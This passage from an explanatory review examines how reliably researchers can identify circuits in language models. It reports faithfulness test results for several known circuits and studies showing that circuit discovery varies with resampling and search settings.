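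In all three, a circuit passes if the test does *not* reject the null hypothesis. Two circuits that a compiler had built into small models passed everything. The four that researchers had discovered in trained models did worse:

| Circuit's task | Inputs where circuit beats model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a repeated sequence (induction) | 3% | Fails | Passes (p = 0.669) | Passes |
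| Name the right person | 24% | Fails | Fails (p = 0.01) | Fails |
| Complete a year with a later one | 7% | Fails | Fails (p = 0.000) | Fails |
| Complete Python documentation | 10% | Fails | Fails (p = 0.01) | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the main results list the Python circuit as minimal, but the appendix says fewer than half its connections stood out from the random ones. The induction circuit may have passed the independence test partly because the test lacked power. The test used 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss a real relationship.

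They also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. At the 0.05 level, a circuit had to beat at least 96 of them to show that it was better than 90% of random circuits. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing equally large random circuits from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could include parts of the tested circuit, removing the Python circuit no longer did clearly more damage than removing random ones.

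Some results depended on the type of ablation. For the name and year tasks, replacing every connection's activity with its activity on an altered prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's connections. This did not happen with zero ablation. A mixture of normal and altered activity may disrupt a model's output more than fully altered activity does.

### Would another researcher find the same circuit?

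Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated automated circuit searches on 100 bootstrap samples of each dataset, using three tasks and three models. They measured the overlap between the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, about the overlap between two 25-connection circuits that share 18 connections. When they used newly generated datasets instead of bootstrap samples, the average was 0.79. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average is above 0.8 under bootstrap resampling.

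They attribute the instability partly to variation between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was often about half its mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the standard error to 5% of the mean, so this variation alone is not a serious problem. But the fast approximations that many searches use had standard deviations larger than the mean. When a search then applies a cut-off, small differences in scores lead to different circuits.

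Changing the search settings had a larger effect. For the year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one setting gave a circuit with 28 connections and another gave a circuit with 10. Their reported overlap of 0.086 means they shared only three. For the name task, circuits with six and nine connections shared one. However, all the name-task circuits disagreed with the full model's answer on at least 69% of inputs, and such poor circuits may vary more than good ones would.

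In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested many more settings, all taken from published code, on the name task in GPT-2 small. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers it mainly uses. A company might include this kind of statement in technical documentation under the EU's AI Act. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common (28%) placed it in late layers.

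Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. These differences also limit the reported median overlap of 4%, since a circuit with 10 connections can't have an overlap above 0.1% with one that has 10,000. Among circuits of equal size, statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits. But both averages include the two largest sizes, where every circuit led to the same statement. Without those sizes, the averages are about 45% and 70%.

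The choice of prompts hardly mattered. The overall disagreement was only 0.1 percentage points lower among circuits found with the same sample of prompts, but 14 points lower, at 59%, among those found with the same measure of performance. Mahale studied only one model and one task, so these percentages may not hold for others. A researcher can check a head from a published circuit by repeating the search under other reasonable settings and reporting how often the head is included.
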